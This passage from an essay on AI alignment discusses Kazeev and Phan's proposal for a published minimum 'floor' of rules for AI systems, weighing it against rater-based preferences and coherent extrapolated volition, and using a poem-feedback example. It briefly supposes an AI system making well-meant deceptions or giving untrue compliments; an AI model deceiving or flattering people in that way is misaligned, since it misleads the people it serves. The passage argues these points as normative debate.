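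This reply works best for accuracy. Results can be checked too, but first someone must decide which results matter. Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal decide this, and treat disputes about goals as legitimate differences above the floor. A school plan might raise pupils' earnings but reduce their independence, and no measurement shows which matters more. The check for lawfulness is also incomplete, because a government can apply a cruel law predictably and to everyone alike. Kazeev and Phan say they are not defending every law and mainly want to stop AI systems from helping with things like bribery and fabricated evidence.

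Another objection is that a few researchers or companies would choose standards for everyone else, whereas ratings at least come from the public. Kazeev and Phan reply that a fair process can still produce a bad rule, and that in practice the "public" means whichever raters a company paid. They want developers to publish the floor with reasons, keep a record of changes and let the people affected challenge it. OpenAI similarly hopes, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), for AI that more people can "understand, and help shape". Publishing a rule makes it easier to criticise, but the developer still decides whether to change it.

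Kazeev and Phan also compare their floor with coherent extrapolated volition. If humanity's idealised wishes favoured some well-meant deceptions, a system built on those wishes would deceive people, whereas the floor would forbid it. The drawback is that the floor would forbid these deceptions even if the idealised judges were right to favour them.

Minimum constraints can rule out a false note about the metre, and perhaps a compliment that the model has reason to think untrue, but they can't rank two goldfish poems that both meet them. How well a model has written a poem for someone depends on what she wanted from it. If she asked for something to cheer her up, her smile this evening may be the right measure. If she wants to enter it in a competition, the developer would do better to have it judged by readers who don't know her and haven't been complimented.
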